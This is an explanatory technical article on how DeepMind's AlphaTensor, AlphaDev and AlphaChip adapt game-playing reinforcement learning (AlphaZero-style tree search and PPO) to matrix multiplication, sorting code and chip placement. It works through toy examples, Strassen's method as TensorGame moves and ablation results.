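# AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip: game-playing methods applied to matrix multiplication, sorting code and chip layout

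## The three systems and the question they raise

Google researchers built AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip to solve design problems by treating each one as a single-player game. AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply grids of numbers in fewer steps, AlphaDev writes very short sorting programs, and AlphaChip arranges components on a computer chip. All three use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program makes choices, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring choices more likely. These methods had their best-known successes in board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, about ten years earlier than experts had expected (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*).

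AlphaTensor works on matrix multiplication, which combines two rectangular grids of numbers into a third. Computers do this constantly in graphics, weather simulation and neural networks. The method taught in school takes eight multiplications of single numbers to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. DeepMind published AlphaTensor in *Nature* on October 5, 2022. The paper, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), reported a method for 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where Strassen's method applied twice needs 49. That result holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. In ordinary arithmetic, the system cut the count for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. The company's announcement, *Discovering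 novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), also reported speed-ups of 10 to 20% on particular processors but named no product that used the new methods. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing society's magazine, called the results "more theoretical than practical at this point".

DeepMind followed with AlphaDev, also published in *Nature*, on June 7, 2023. A program that sorts a long list usually breaks it into pieces and repeatedly calls a small routine to sort a few items at a time, so removing one instruction from that routine saves one instruction on every call. AlphaDev wrote such routines in assembly code, where each line is a single processor operation. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaDev needed 17 instructions to sort three items, against 18 in the best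 human version, and 42 against 46 for five items. For four items, it matched the human count of 28. According to *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), the sorting routines went into libc++, a standard library for the C++ programming language, and a routine for hashing (turning data into short codes for quick lookup) went into the open-source Abseil library.

AlphaChip is the oldest of the three, though it got its name only in September 2024. It does macro placement, which means choosing positions on a chip for the large components, such as blocks of memory, so that the wires between them stay short and uncrowded. A team from Google's research and chip-design groups released a preprint in April 2020 and a *Nature* paper in June 2021. The *Nature* paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), claimed layouts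 as good as or better than those of human engineers, in under six hours instead of months. It also reported that Google had already used some of the layouts in the production design of a TPU, the company's own chip for running neural networks. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists three further TPU generations that used the system's layouts. Outsiders dispute how good the layouts are. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov accuses the Google team of withholding steps and data needed to reproduce the 2021 paper. Goldie and colleagues reply that the main attempt to reproduce the work left out the system's training on earlier chips.

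### A toy game and its vocabulary

Suppose a player starts with the number 1 and wants to reach 10. On each move, the player either adds 1 or doubles the number, and loses one point. A player who has not reached 10 after six moves loses another ten points.

The *state* is everything that matters about the present position, which here means the current number and how many moves the player has used. An *action* is a move. An *episode* is one play-through from the first state to the last, and the *reward* is the points won or lost along the way. A player who always takes the biggest step toward 10 will double to 2, 4 and 8 and then add 1 twice, which takes five moves. A player who looks ahead will take the smaller step from 4 to 5 and then double to 10, ending the episode after four moves with a score of −4.

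A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, usually in the form of probabilities. A policy network is a neural network that supplies these probabilities. A value network takes a state and predicts the score still to come. At 4, where the best play takes two more moves, a well-trained value network would output −2. A player with an accurate value network hardly needs to look ahead, because comparing the network's predictions for 5 and 8 is enough to choose the next move.

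Two other programs are separate from the player. The *simulator* computes what state follows from an action. For example, given the state 4 and the action "add 1", it returns 5. A player with a simulator can try long sequences of moves before committing to one. The *evaluator* scores the finished result. In the toy game it is a counter that runs almost instantly, but in real design work it can be the bottleneck. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) note that chip designers may wait up to 72 hours for industrial software to assess one layout. Reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of scored examples, so they wanted an evaluator that would run in a few milliseconds. They built a quick estimate, the *proxy cost*, from the length and crowding of the wires.

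Last, the *interface* is the actions a player may take and what the player observes. The toy interface has two buttons and a display. Neither button subtracts, so no player can, however skilled.

The same words describe the three systems. AlphaTensor's board is a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers, that represents the multiplication problem.

| | Toy game | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | AlphaChip |
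| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | Current number, moves used | What is left of the tensor | Program so far, contents of memory and registers | Partly filled chip, list of components and wires |
| Action | Add 1 or double | Subtract one simple tensor | Append one instruction | Put the next macro in a grid cell |
| Simulator | Arithmetic | Tensor subtraction | Execution of the program on test inputs | Update of the grid, only after each move |
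| Evaluator | Move count | Move count, or measured running time | Correctness tests, plus program length or measured running time | Proxy cost |

### Where the narrowness might lie

Programs that play board games are the standard example of *narrowness*: high capability at one task and none outside it. According to Plaat, chess programs since Alan Turing's 1952 proposal have combined a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores each position. Deep Blue, which used this design, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined the consequences of its moves far more thoroughly than any person could, but it could use that ability only to choose chess moves.

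There are two possible explanations for this. The first is that the limit lies in the *planner*, the part of a system that chooses actions by estimating their consequences. On this account, the program's method of looking ahead works for chess and is useless elsewhere. The second is that the limit lies in the interface. The planner might be able to handle all sorts of problems, but it receives only boards and outputs only legal moves, so all it can do is play chess. Both explanations fit everything the finished program does. They differ on what would happen if somebody connected the same planner to different actions and observations, which is why the question is worth asking about systems that apply game-playing methods to code and chips.

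The planner contains a search algorithm, which is a general procedure for exploring sequences of actions, and learned weights, which are the numbers that training has fixed in the policy and value networks. Neither can look ahead without a simulator. The search algorithm, the weights and the simulator can differ in how narrow they are, so "the planner" is too coarse a term here.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, shows this best. It combines the networks with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of simulated futures and concentrates on the promising branches. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran it on Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same settings and network design, except for one adjustment to the random noise that makes it try unusual moves. It lost none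 of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program full of hand-made chess knowledge. These results are good evidence that the search algorithm is not specific to one game. However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero, with its own weights, for each game. They also had to supply the rules each time, both to drive the simulator and to encode the board and the moves.

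The toy game shows why weights transfer badly. If the target changes from 10 to 9, a network that has learned to add 1 at 4 makes a mistake, because the shortest route is now 4, 8, 9. A search algorithm needs no change. It tries both moves in the simulator and finds the new route, though more slowly if the old networks favor the wrong move. Weights can still work for more than one problem if they are trained on more than one. Fawzi and colleagues trained one AlphaTensor network on many matrix sizes and found that practice on some sizes helped with others, and AlphaChip's designers trained it on a range of chip blocks so that it would do better on new ones. The weights are also easy to separate from the rest of a system. In a later revision, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compares a version of *Circuit Training*, the open-source release of AlphaChip,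 trained from scratch with one that starts from weights Google had released.

The simulator is the most specialized part, since a program for subtracting tensors can't simulate processor instructions. But someone has to write it only once per game, and sometimes not at all. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that AlphaZero plans with the true rules, while its relative MuZero learns its own model of what follows from each action and plans with that.

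### Two planners and an exception

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev both extend AlphaZero, and both run a tree search guided by a neural network before choosing each move. AlphaChip does not extend AlphaZero, though people often describe all three systems as AlphaZero applied to engineering.

AlphaChip works differently, without tree search. Mirhoseini and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that plays out whole episodes and then shifts the policy network towards the choices that scored well. To place a macro, the trained system runs the policy network once and takes the result. Mirhoseini and colleagues did compare chip layout to a game whose pieces, board and winning conditions vary, and DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* likens the system to AlphaGo and AlphaZero. But the 2021 paper says that the underlying problem is a "contextual bandit",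 meaning one decision with one reward, and that the team recast it as a sequence of moves because this made the constraints on a layout easier to handle. Critics quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* objected to the "Alpha" in the name, which they saw as borrowing the reputation of AlphaGo and of DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold.

AlphaChip is as limited to its task as AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are, even though it has no search algorithm. Tree search is therefore not necessary for a system to be narrow, whatever it contributes to the quality of the results. We cannot tell from AlphaChip whether the weights or the interface limit it to this task, because both handle only chip layouts.

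### Two tests

Researchers can test what each part of a system contributes by changing it and leaving the others alone. One such test keeps the game but changes the search method. Mankowitz and colleagues did this with AlphaDev-S, which uses the same processor instructions and correctness checks as AlphaDev but finds programs by random edits instead of tree search. If a replacement like this does about as well, much of the original system's success must have come from the game, with its well-chosen set of moves and fast evaluator. If it does badly, the original search method was contributing something, though that alone would not make the method narrow. Such swaps seldom change only one thing. AlphaDev-S had to optimize for short programs because measuring the running time of every edited program would have taken far too long, while AlphaDev could optimize directly for speed.

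The other test keeps the search method and changes the game. The change can be small, as when Fawzi and colleagues added measured running time to AlphaTensor's reward and left the rest of the game unchanged, or as large as the move from Go to matrix multiplication. If the search method works only after fresh training, the method is general but the weights were specific to the old game. If it works without fresh training, the weights were general too.

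Success in a new domain is stronger evidence that a search algorithm is general when people had to rebuild less of it. AlphaZero went from Go to chess with a new set of rules and a new round of training. AlphaTensor also needed a network designed for tensors, millions of artificial practice problems and a way to exploit the symmetries of matrix multiplication. According to the *Nature* paper, these additions substantially improved on a plain AlphaZero. A search algorithm that needs this much help is less general than the list of its applications suggests. Chess, tensors and sorting code also all have closed interfaces, so success at them shows only that the algorithm can move between small, well-defined sets of actions with a reliable simulator and a clear score. Testing whether it could cope without these conditions would require a wider interface.

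## The search procedure taken from board games

Before each move, AlphaZero tries hundreds of continuations from the current state and then plays a move that many of them began with. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev use modified versions of this procedure, but AlphaChip does not use it.

### One move

The program records its simulations in a tree. The root is the current state, and each branch is an action that leads to a new state. For every branch, the program keeps three numbers. The visit count n is the number of simulations that have taken the branch, and Q is the average score they led to. The prior P is the probability that the policy network gave to the action.

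A simulation begins with *selection*. The program starts at the root and works its way down the tree. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where N is the total number of visits to all the actions in that state, and c is a setting that controls how much the program explores. The part after Q is a bonus for actions that the policy network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. An action's bonus shrinks when a simulation takes it and grows slowly when simulations take its rivals. As Mankowitz and colleagues describe it, the rule follows the policy network closely at first and gradually shifts towards the actions with the best estimated value.

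Selection stops when the program reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. In the next step, *expansion*, the program adds this state and gives it a branch for every legal action. During *evaluation*, it runs the neural network once on the new state to get priors for the new branches and a prediction of the score still to come. Older versions of Monte Carlo tree search usually finished the game with random moves to get a score. In the last step, *backup*, the program carries the result back up to the root, adding 1 to the visit count of each branch along the way and updating its average.

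The toy game shows why the bonus matters. The player there tries to reach 10 by adding 1 or doubling, and each move costs a point. Suppose the player is at 4 and nine simulations have passed through this state. Eight of them doubled and one added 1. The policy network gives doubling a prior of 0.6 and adding 1 a prior of 0.4. With c set to 1, the next selection looks like this:

| Action | Visits n | Average Q | Bonus | Total |
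| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double | 8 | −2.8 | 0.6 × 3 / 9 = 0.2 | −2.6 |
| Add 1 | 1 | −3.0 | 0.4 × 3 / 2 = 0.6 | −2.4 |

The averages are in the wrong order. The game takes three more moves if the program doubles here and only two if it adds 1, but the poorly trained value network predicted −2 at 5, where the correct value is −1. The bonus still makes the program try adding 1 again. This time the simulation goes from 5 to 10, which ends the game, so the program backs up a true score of −2 instead of a prediction. The average for adding 1 rises to −2.5, better than the average for doubling, and the program will choose adding 1 again in the next simulation.

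After the simulations finish, AlphaZero chooses its move using only the visit counts at the root. It plays the most visited action in matches, but in training it picks at random in proportion to the counts to keep the games varied. Counts are more reliable than averages because one lucky simulation can give an action a high average, but an action collects hundreds of visits only if its average stays high. Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in training, which took 40 milliseconds in chess and 200 in Go.

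*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., *Science*, 2018), the fuller account of AlphaZero, reports a longer match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

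Tree search alone can't explain this result. Earlier chess programs that used MCTS were much weaker than those that used alpha-beta search, the traditional method, which assumes the best reply at every turn. Programs that combined alpha-beta with neural networks had not caught up with the best hand-made ones either. Silver and colleagues suggest that MCTS suits neural networks because it averages over many positions, so the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta passes the largest errors up to the root. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with the earlier programs' results.

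### How the search trains the network

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays games against itself. Each position in these games becomes a training example. The policy network's target is the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and the value network's target is the final result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

In the toy game, suppose the search at 4 runs 800 simulations and 700 of them add 1. The policy target is then 0.875 for adding 1 and 0.125 for doubling, where the network had said 0.4 and 0.6. If the player goes on to reach 10 in two moves, the value target is −2. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity

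(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

Here v is the predicted score, z is the actual score, p is the network's probability for each action, and π is each action's share of the search's visits. The sum runs over all actions. The last term penalizes large weights θ, and k sets the strength of the penalty.

The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network that guides it would choose alone. The network learns to produce immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search then starts from better priors and spends fewer simulations on poor moves, so it produces better training targets. Nobody has to supply examples of good play, but the loop requires many games. In the preprint's training run, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate them.

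AlphaZero was partly a simplification of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, so AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of each position and randomly rotated or reflected the board before running the network during a search. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero did neither. It still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero in the 2018 match.

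### What the search needs from outside

The search must be given the legal actions in each state, the state that follows each action, and the score of a finished game. The selection formula uses counts (N and n), an average (Q), a value from the network (P) and a setting (c), none of which is specific to chess. Backup is arithmetic on the same numbers, and the training formula compares predictions with visit counts and results.

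Silver and colleagues report that, besides the rules, the only knowledge of the games they gave AlphaZero was a network layout that matches the board's grid, a limit on game length, and the typical number of legal moves, which sets the amount of random noise. The encoding of moves seems to have mattered little. For chess, the team arranged 4,672 possible moves by starting square and type of movement, but a plain list gave almost the same final strength after slightly slower training.

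General game-playing programs existed before AlphaZero, but they were weak compared with specialized ones. Plaat credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

AlphaZero implicitly requires a problem in which it can list every legal action, return to an earlier state to try a different one, and get a numerical score at the end. A chemist choosing the next step of an experiment can't first try 800 versions of it and restore the sample after each one.

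The simulator also has to be fast. If a game lasts 80 moves, counting both players, and each of the 800 simulations per move adds one new state to the tree, the game takes 64,000 calls to the simulator. Playing 44 million training games of that length would take nearly 3 trillion calls. A chess program can update a board in far less than a millisecond. If each call took a second, choosing one move would take more than 13 minutes.

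The simulator must also be accurate, because selection favors the moves that score best. If a faulty simulator lets a rook pass through a pawn and win the queen, the search will run more and more simulations of that line. A more thorough search can make the problem worse because it has more chances to find such an error.

### Learning the rules

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the simulator with learned networks. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes three networks. The first turns what the system observes, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a *hidden state*, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, the same outputs that AlphaZero's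 network produces. The search can then build its tree entirely out of hidden states.

The hidden states are trained to support accurate predictions of the quantities the search uses. They don't have to describe the board in a form a person could read, and the learned rules may leave out details that never affect a decision. With this design, MuZero matched the superhuman level of earlier systems at chess, shogi and Go. It also set a new record on a collection of Atari video games, where AlphaZero's kind of planning had been hard to use because the player isn't given the rules.

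MuZero shows that the search algorithm can work without hand-written rules. It still needs a real game to learn from, with a fixed set of actions and a score. Learning the rules also adds a risk that the search may exploit errors in them, as it would errors in a simulator. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev had less need for a learned model, because a computer can subtract tensors and run short programs quickly and without error.

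### Too many moves to list

A different requirement, the list of legal actions, was hard to meet in AlphaTensor's game. A move consists of three lists of small whole numbers, and Fawzi and colleagues count more than a trillion possible moves in most of the interesting cases. That is too many for any program to give each move a branch, or for any network to output a separate probability for each.

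AlphaTensor therefore uses *Sampled AlphaZero*, an earlier extension of the method. When the search reaches a new state, the network generates a fixed number of complete moves, each piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. The search adds branches to the tree for these moves only. Each move's prior is its share of the sample, so a move that appears twice in four draws has a prior of 0.5.

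This gives the learned weights more control over the search. In AlphaZero, any legal move with a prior above zero will eventually get a visit, because its bonus keeps growing while simulations go to other moves. In AlphaTensor, a move that the network fails to propose in some state has no branch there, and further simulations won't add one. An untrained network would propose a handful of random moves out of a trillion, so in a space of this size the search depends heavily on weights trained for the problem, though the algorithm itself may be general.

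The team also changed how the search handles repeated states. AlphaTensor's moves are subtractions, so their order doesn't affect the remaining tensor. Seven different moves can be made in 5,040 orders, all of which end at the same tensor. A plain search tree would evaluate each of these end points separately. AlphaTensor uses a *transposition table* to detect when two sequences have reached the same tensor and combine their results. Stockfish also has one, but AlphaZero had left it out along with the other traditional chess-engine techniques.

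Some moves are also duplicates. Reversing the signs in two of a move's three lists leaves the tensor the move subtracts unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The program merges such moves and adds up their priors. It also applies a random symmetry to the tensor before running the network on a new state, then reverses the change in the output. AlphaGo Zero similarly rotated the board at random, a step that AlphaZero's designers removed to make the method more general.

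Because AlphaTensor shares results and keeps the part of the tree below the move it has just played, some states start a search with ten times as many visits as others. To stop these counts from dominating, the program flattens the visit counts for a state's actions once the state's total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 100 and a state has 10,000 visits, split 6,400 to 3,600 between two actions, the formula takes the square root of each action's count. This gives 80 and 60, so the first action's share drops from 64% to 57%.

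AlphaZero's value network predicts the average result, which makes sense in a game against an opponent because a player who gambles on the opponent making a mistake will often lose. AlphaTensor's network instead predicts the whole range of likely scores, and the search uses the average of the top quarter.

Suppose the search is comparing two states, and the network predicts eight outcomes for each. All eight from the first state use 49 multiplications. From the second, two use 47 and six use 53. The second is worse on average, at 51.5, but its top quarter averages 47. It is the better choice when looking for a new method, because a failure only uses up computing time and a method can be kept once it is found. The same moves always lead to the same tensor, so anyone can repeat a lucky run exactly. A "risk-seeking" value based on the top quarter would be a poor choice in a game with dice, where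 a good result might never come up again.

Some of these changes depend more on matrix multiplication than others. Sampling would help in any game with too many moves to list, and the risk-seeking value suits any deterministic search for a single best answer. The transposition table saves work wherever different sequences of moves lead to the same state. Merging moves by their signs and transforming the tensor both work only because of the algebra of this game.

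### A score that takes too long to measure

AlphaDev had difficulty scoring programs by speed because a single measurement of a sorting program's running time is unreliable. The time depends on the processor and on whatever else the machine is doing. For each program that it timed during training, AlphaDev's benchmarking service took 1,000 measurements across ten machines, each covering 10,000 random inputs, for a total of 10 million runs of the sorting routine. The team then used the fifth percentile, a time near the fast end of the range, assuming that most disturbances slow a program down.

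Measuring every program in the search tree this way would make the search extremely slow. Mankowitz and colleagues instead gave the network two value outputs, or *heads*. One predicts whether the finished program will be correct, and the other its latency. The latency head is trained on measured running times, but the search itself uses only predictions. AlphaDev had to measure fewer than one in 50,000 of the programs it generated.

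The team found that two heads worked substantially better than one when the goal was real running time. A likely reason is that correctness and latency respond differently to the same change, since one wrong instruction can stop a program from sorting while barely changing how long it takes. A single head that predicts the combined score has to learn both patterns at once.

AlphaZero's value network lets the search stop before the end of a game. AlphaDev's latency head also avoids most of the latency measurements of completed programs. Training still requires the evaluator, and the search can find fast programs only as well as the network can predict which ones are fast.

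### Placement without search

AlphaChip has no search tree, visit counts or backup. Mirhoseini and colleagues started from a contextual bandit problem, in which the context is the list of components and wires and the single decision is the complete layout. The problem does not require a sequence of moves, because there is no opponent and no new information arrives between placing one component and the next.

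The team treated layout as a series of moves to handle the constraints. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 cells, and many of them break the rules by crowding or overlapping the parts. Because the program places one macro at a time, it can work out after each step which cells are still allowed and set the probability of the others to zero. The policy network then chooses one cell from a grid that typically has about 30 rows and 30 columns.

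After each complete layout, PPO compares the score with what the value network predicted. The difference gives each choice an *advantage* A, which is positive if things went better than expected. Training then increases the average of

min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

where r is the new probability of a choice divided by its old probability, and "clip" keeps r within a narrow range around 1. Suppose that range runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and the old policy gave some cell a probability of 0.10. If the layout turned out well, training gains from raising the probability to 0.12, but raising it to 0.15 earns nothing more. If the layout turned out badly, there is likewise nothing to gain from going below 0.08. The limit keeps one unusual layout from changing the policy too much.

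AlphaZero trains its network to match the results of a search that compares many possible continuations from the same state. AlphaChip uses PPO, which learns only from the scores of the layouts that the policy happened to produce. This requires less from the simulator, because AlphaChip never has to go back to a half-finished layout and try another cell. After training, AlphaChip doesn't use its value network to choose where a macro goes.

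A trained AlphaChip can lay out a new chip block in less than a second on one graphics processor, running the policy network only once per macro. Mirhoseini and colleagues call this "zero-shot" placement because the system has not trained on that block. For the layouts they compared with human work, they let the system continue training on the new block for up to six hours, placing the whole block repeatedly and updating the weights after each round of scores. AlphaChip therefore explores alternatives during training and stores what it learns in the weights, whereas AlphaZero also searches before every move and discards most of the alternatives it considered when the game ends.

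## Matrix multiplication as a game

AlphaTensor applies AlphaZero's search to matrix multiplication, which requires a game in which every successful play-through is a method for multiplying matrices. Mathematicians had long treated a fast multiplication method as a way of splitting a particular three-dimensional array of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication per piece. Fawzi and colleagues turned this into TensorGame, in which the player removes one piece from the array per move.

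### Eight multiplications or seven

Take two 2 × 2 matrices A and B and number their entries in reading order, so that a1 and a2 are the top row of A, and a3 and a4 are the bottom row. The school method computes the product C like this:

c1 = a1b1 + a2b3, c2 = a1b2 + a2b4

c3 = a3b1 + a4b3, c4 = a3b2 + a4b4

The school method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications and four additions. Strassen's method uses seven multiplications but 18 additions and subtractions, which is usually slower if the entries are single numbers. It is faster when the entries are themselves large enough matrices, because the extra additions then take less time than the multiplication they save. Doubling the width of two matrices makes adding them four times as much work, but multiplying them by the school method eight times as much.

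The saving also compounds. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so a program can use Strassen's method on the blocks and again within each block product. That takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. A small improvement for a small matrix size is therefore worth looking for.

### The multiplication tensor

The tensor for 2 × 2 multiplication is a 4 × 4 × 4 array whose three axes stand for the entries of A, B and C. The cell at position (i, j, k) is 1 if the product of ai and bj is a term in ck, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells are 1. Two of them are (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1), because c1 = a1b1 + a2b3. The array describes the multiplication operation, so it is the same whatever numbers the matrices contain.

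A *rank-one tensor* is an array that three lists of numbers, u, v and w, can generate by multiplication. Its cell at (i, j, k) is ui × vj × wk. Each such tensor corresponds to one multiplication in an algorithm:

m = (u1a1 + u2a2 + u3a3 + u4a4) × (v1b1 + v2b2 + v3b3 + v4b4)

The list u gives the combination of A's entries to use, and v gives the combination of B's entries. The algorithm multiplies the two combinations to get m, then adds w1 × m to c1, w2 × m to c2, and so on. Expanding m shows that this step adds the product aibj to ck with coefficient ui × vj × wk, which is the number in cell (i, j, k) of the rank-one tensor.

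If R rank-one tensors add up to the multiplication tensor, the R corresponding steps form an algorithm with R multiplications, because each entry of the output matrix gets exactly the products it needs and all other products cancel. Multiplying by a fixed coefficient such as 2 doesn't count, because addition can do the same job.

The smallest possible R is the tensor's *rank*. Efficient ways to compute the rank of a two-dimensional matrix have existed for more than two centuries. For three-dimensional tensors the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The rank is unknown even for 3 × 3 matrix multiplication.

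### Strassen's method as seven moves

The school method splits the 2 × 2 tensor into eight rank-one tensors, each containing a single 1. Strassen's method needs only seven, but they overlap. The table lists his seven terms as moves in TensorGame, in one possible order. The board starts with eight non-zero cells, and the last column counts how many are left after each move.

| Move | Multiplication | u | v | w | Non-zero cells left |
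| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a1(b2 − b4) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 10 |
| 2 | (a1 + a2)b4 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | 10 |
| 3 | (a3 + a4)b1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 12 |
| 4 | a4(b3 − b1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 12 |
| 5 | (a3 − a1)(b1 + b2) | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 10 |
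| 6 | (a2 − a4)(b3 + b4) | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 8 |
| 7 | (a1 + a4)(b1 + b4) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

In the first move, w has a 1 in the second and fourth places, so the product a1(b2 − b4) goes into c2 and c4. Before the move, the part of the board for c2 contains a1b2 + a2b4. The move subtracts a1b2 − a1b4, which leaves a1b4 + a2b4, or (a1 + a2)b4. What is left of c2 now needs one multiplication instead of two, and the second move supplies it.

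The first move also adds two unwanted terms, −a1b2 and a1b4, to the part of the board for c4, and later moves have to cancel them. In total, it clears one cell and fills three that were empty.

After six moves, the board has eight non-zero cells, as many as at the start. A player who judged positions by counting non-zero cells would see no progress until the last move clears them all. Any of Strassen's seven terms increases the count if played first, so a player who always took the move that looked best at the time would miss this route, as in the toy game.

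### The rules of TensorGame

The player observes the remaining tensor, the most recent moves (usually the last seven, written as rank-one tensors), and the number of the current move. An action is a choice of u, v and w, whose entries must be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 in ordinary arithmetic, or 0 or 1 in arithmetic modulo 2. The simulator subtracts the resulting rank-one tensor and returns what is left.

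For 2 × 2 matrices, the three lists have 12 entries in total, which gives 5^12, or about 244 million, possible moves. For 4 × 4 matrices, they have 48 entries, which gives about 3.6 × 10^33 possible moves. Fawzi and colleagues estimate that this is about 30 orders of magnitude more than in Go.

The player loses one point for each move. The game ends when every cell is zero or when the player has made 125 moves, which is also the number of multiplications the school method takes for 5 × 5 matrices, the largest size in training. If any cells are still nonzero at that point, the player loses more points based on how much work remains. To estimate this, the program cuts the remaining tensor into two-dimensional slices and adds up their matrix ranks. The sum is an upper limit on the tensor's rank. For the starting tensor for 2 × 2 matrices, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, the school method's count,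 although the true rank is 7.

Every game that clears the board scores higher than every game that doesn't. A successful game scores at least −125, while the penalty for an uncleared board is at least one point, which puts a failed game at −126 or lower. A successful game's score is exactly minus the number of multiplications.

Clearing the board also proves that the algorithm is correct. If R moves reduce the starting tensor to zero, the R pieces subtracted add up to that tensor. By the argument above, they form an algorithm that works for every pair of matrices, so nobody has to test it on examples. The simulator and evaluator also use exact whole-number arithmetic, so rounding errors can't make a wrong algorithm look correct. Numerical methods for splitting tensors lack this guarantee because they adjust the coefficients continuously and usually end with an approximate answer, which people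 then have to turn into an exact one.

The score doesn't reflect the number of additions, the growth of rounding errors or the algorithm's running time on a real processor, although the team later added running time to the reward. Winning a game in 47 moves also doesn't prove that it can't be won in 46.

The rules exclude some valid methods as well. In 1968, the mathematician Shmuel Winograd published a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen. It relies on the identity

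x1y1 + x2y2 = (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) − x1x2 − y1y2

where the x's come from a row of A and the y's from a column of B. The method saves work because it can compute x1x2 once and reuse it for the whole row. No TensorGame move can express the product (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1), since each bracket mixes entries from both matrices. There is a good reason to exclude it. The identity assumes that xy equals yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so Winograd's method can't work on blocks. Still, the restriction comes from the game, and a better search would not remove it.

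### What people built in

Fawzi and colleagues gave AlphaTensor no known multiplication algorithms to imitate. They did give it a good deal of knowledge about tensors.

Some of this knowledge is built into the design of the neural network. Reordering the slices of a tensor does not change its rank, so the team designed a network that ignores their order. It converts the tensor into three square grids, which correspond to viewing the array from three sides. It then passes information between the grids using *attention*, in which each element gathers information from others. For the largest tensor, with 25 × 25 × 25 cells, attention operates within groups of only 50 elements. According to Fawzi and colleagues, this design is more efficient than standard attention over all elements and gives better results.

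The team also produced 5 million practice problems by building tensors from known pieces, which is much easier than splitting a tensor into a few pieces. For each problem, the program picked a number of pieces between 1 and 125, filled their lists with random entries and added the pieces together. About 80% of the entries were 0, and nearly all the rest were 1 or −1. The network received the sum and learned to predict the pieces. These random tensors differ from the ones in matrix multiplication, but training on them together with AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone. The random tensors made up 90% of the training data for the first 10,000 updates and 25% after that.

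A third addition was the *change of basis*, which rewrites the same problem in different coordinates. For example, a player could describe the top row of A using p = a1 + a2 and q = a2 instead of a1 and a2. This changes the numbers on the board but not the rank, and the program can translate any solution back. The team generated 100,000 random changes of basis and started nearly every game in one of them, so AlphaTensor had many boards for the same problem and needed a good solution on only one.

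Before running the network on a new state, AlphaTensor applies a random *signed permutation*, a simpler change of basis that only reorders the coordinates and reverses some of their signs. Because the order of moves doesn't matter, the program could also create another training example by swapping a random move in a finished game with the last one.

Fawzi and colleagues measured what each of these parts contributed by repeating the search for a 4 × 4 algorithm in ordinary arithmetic with one part removed each time.

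| Part removed | Multiplications in the best algorithm found |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49 |
| Artificial practice problems | 64 |
| AlphaTensor's own games | 60 |
| Changes of basis | 58 |
| Signed permutations | 53 |
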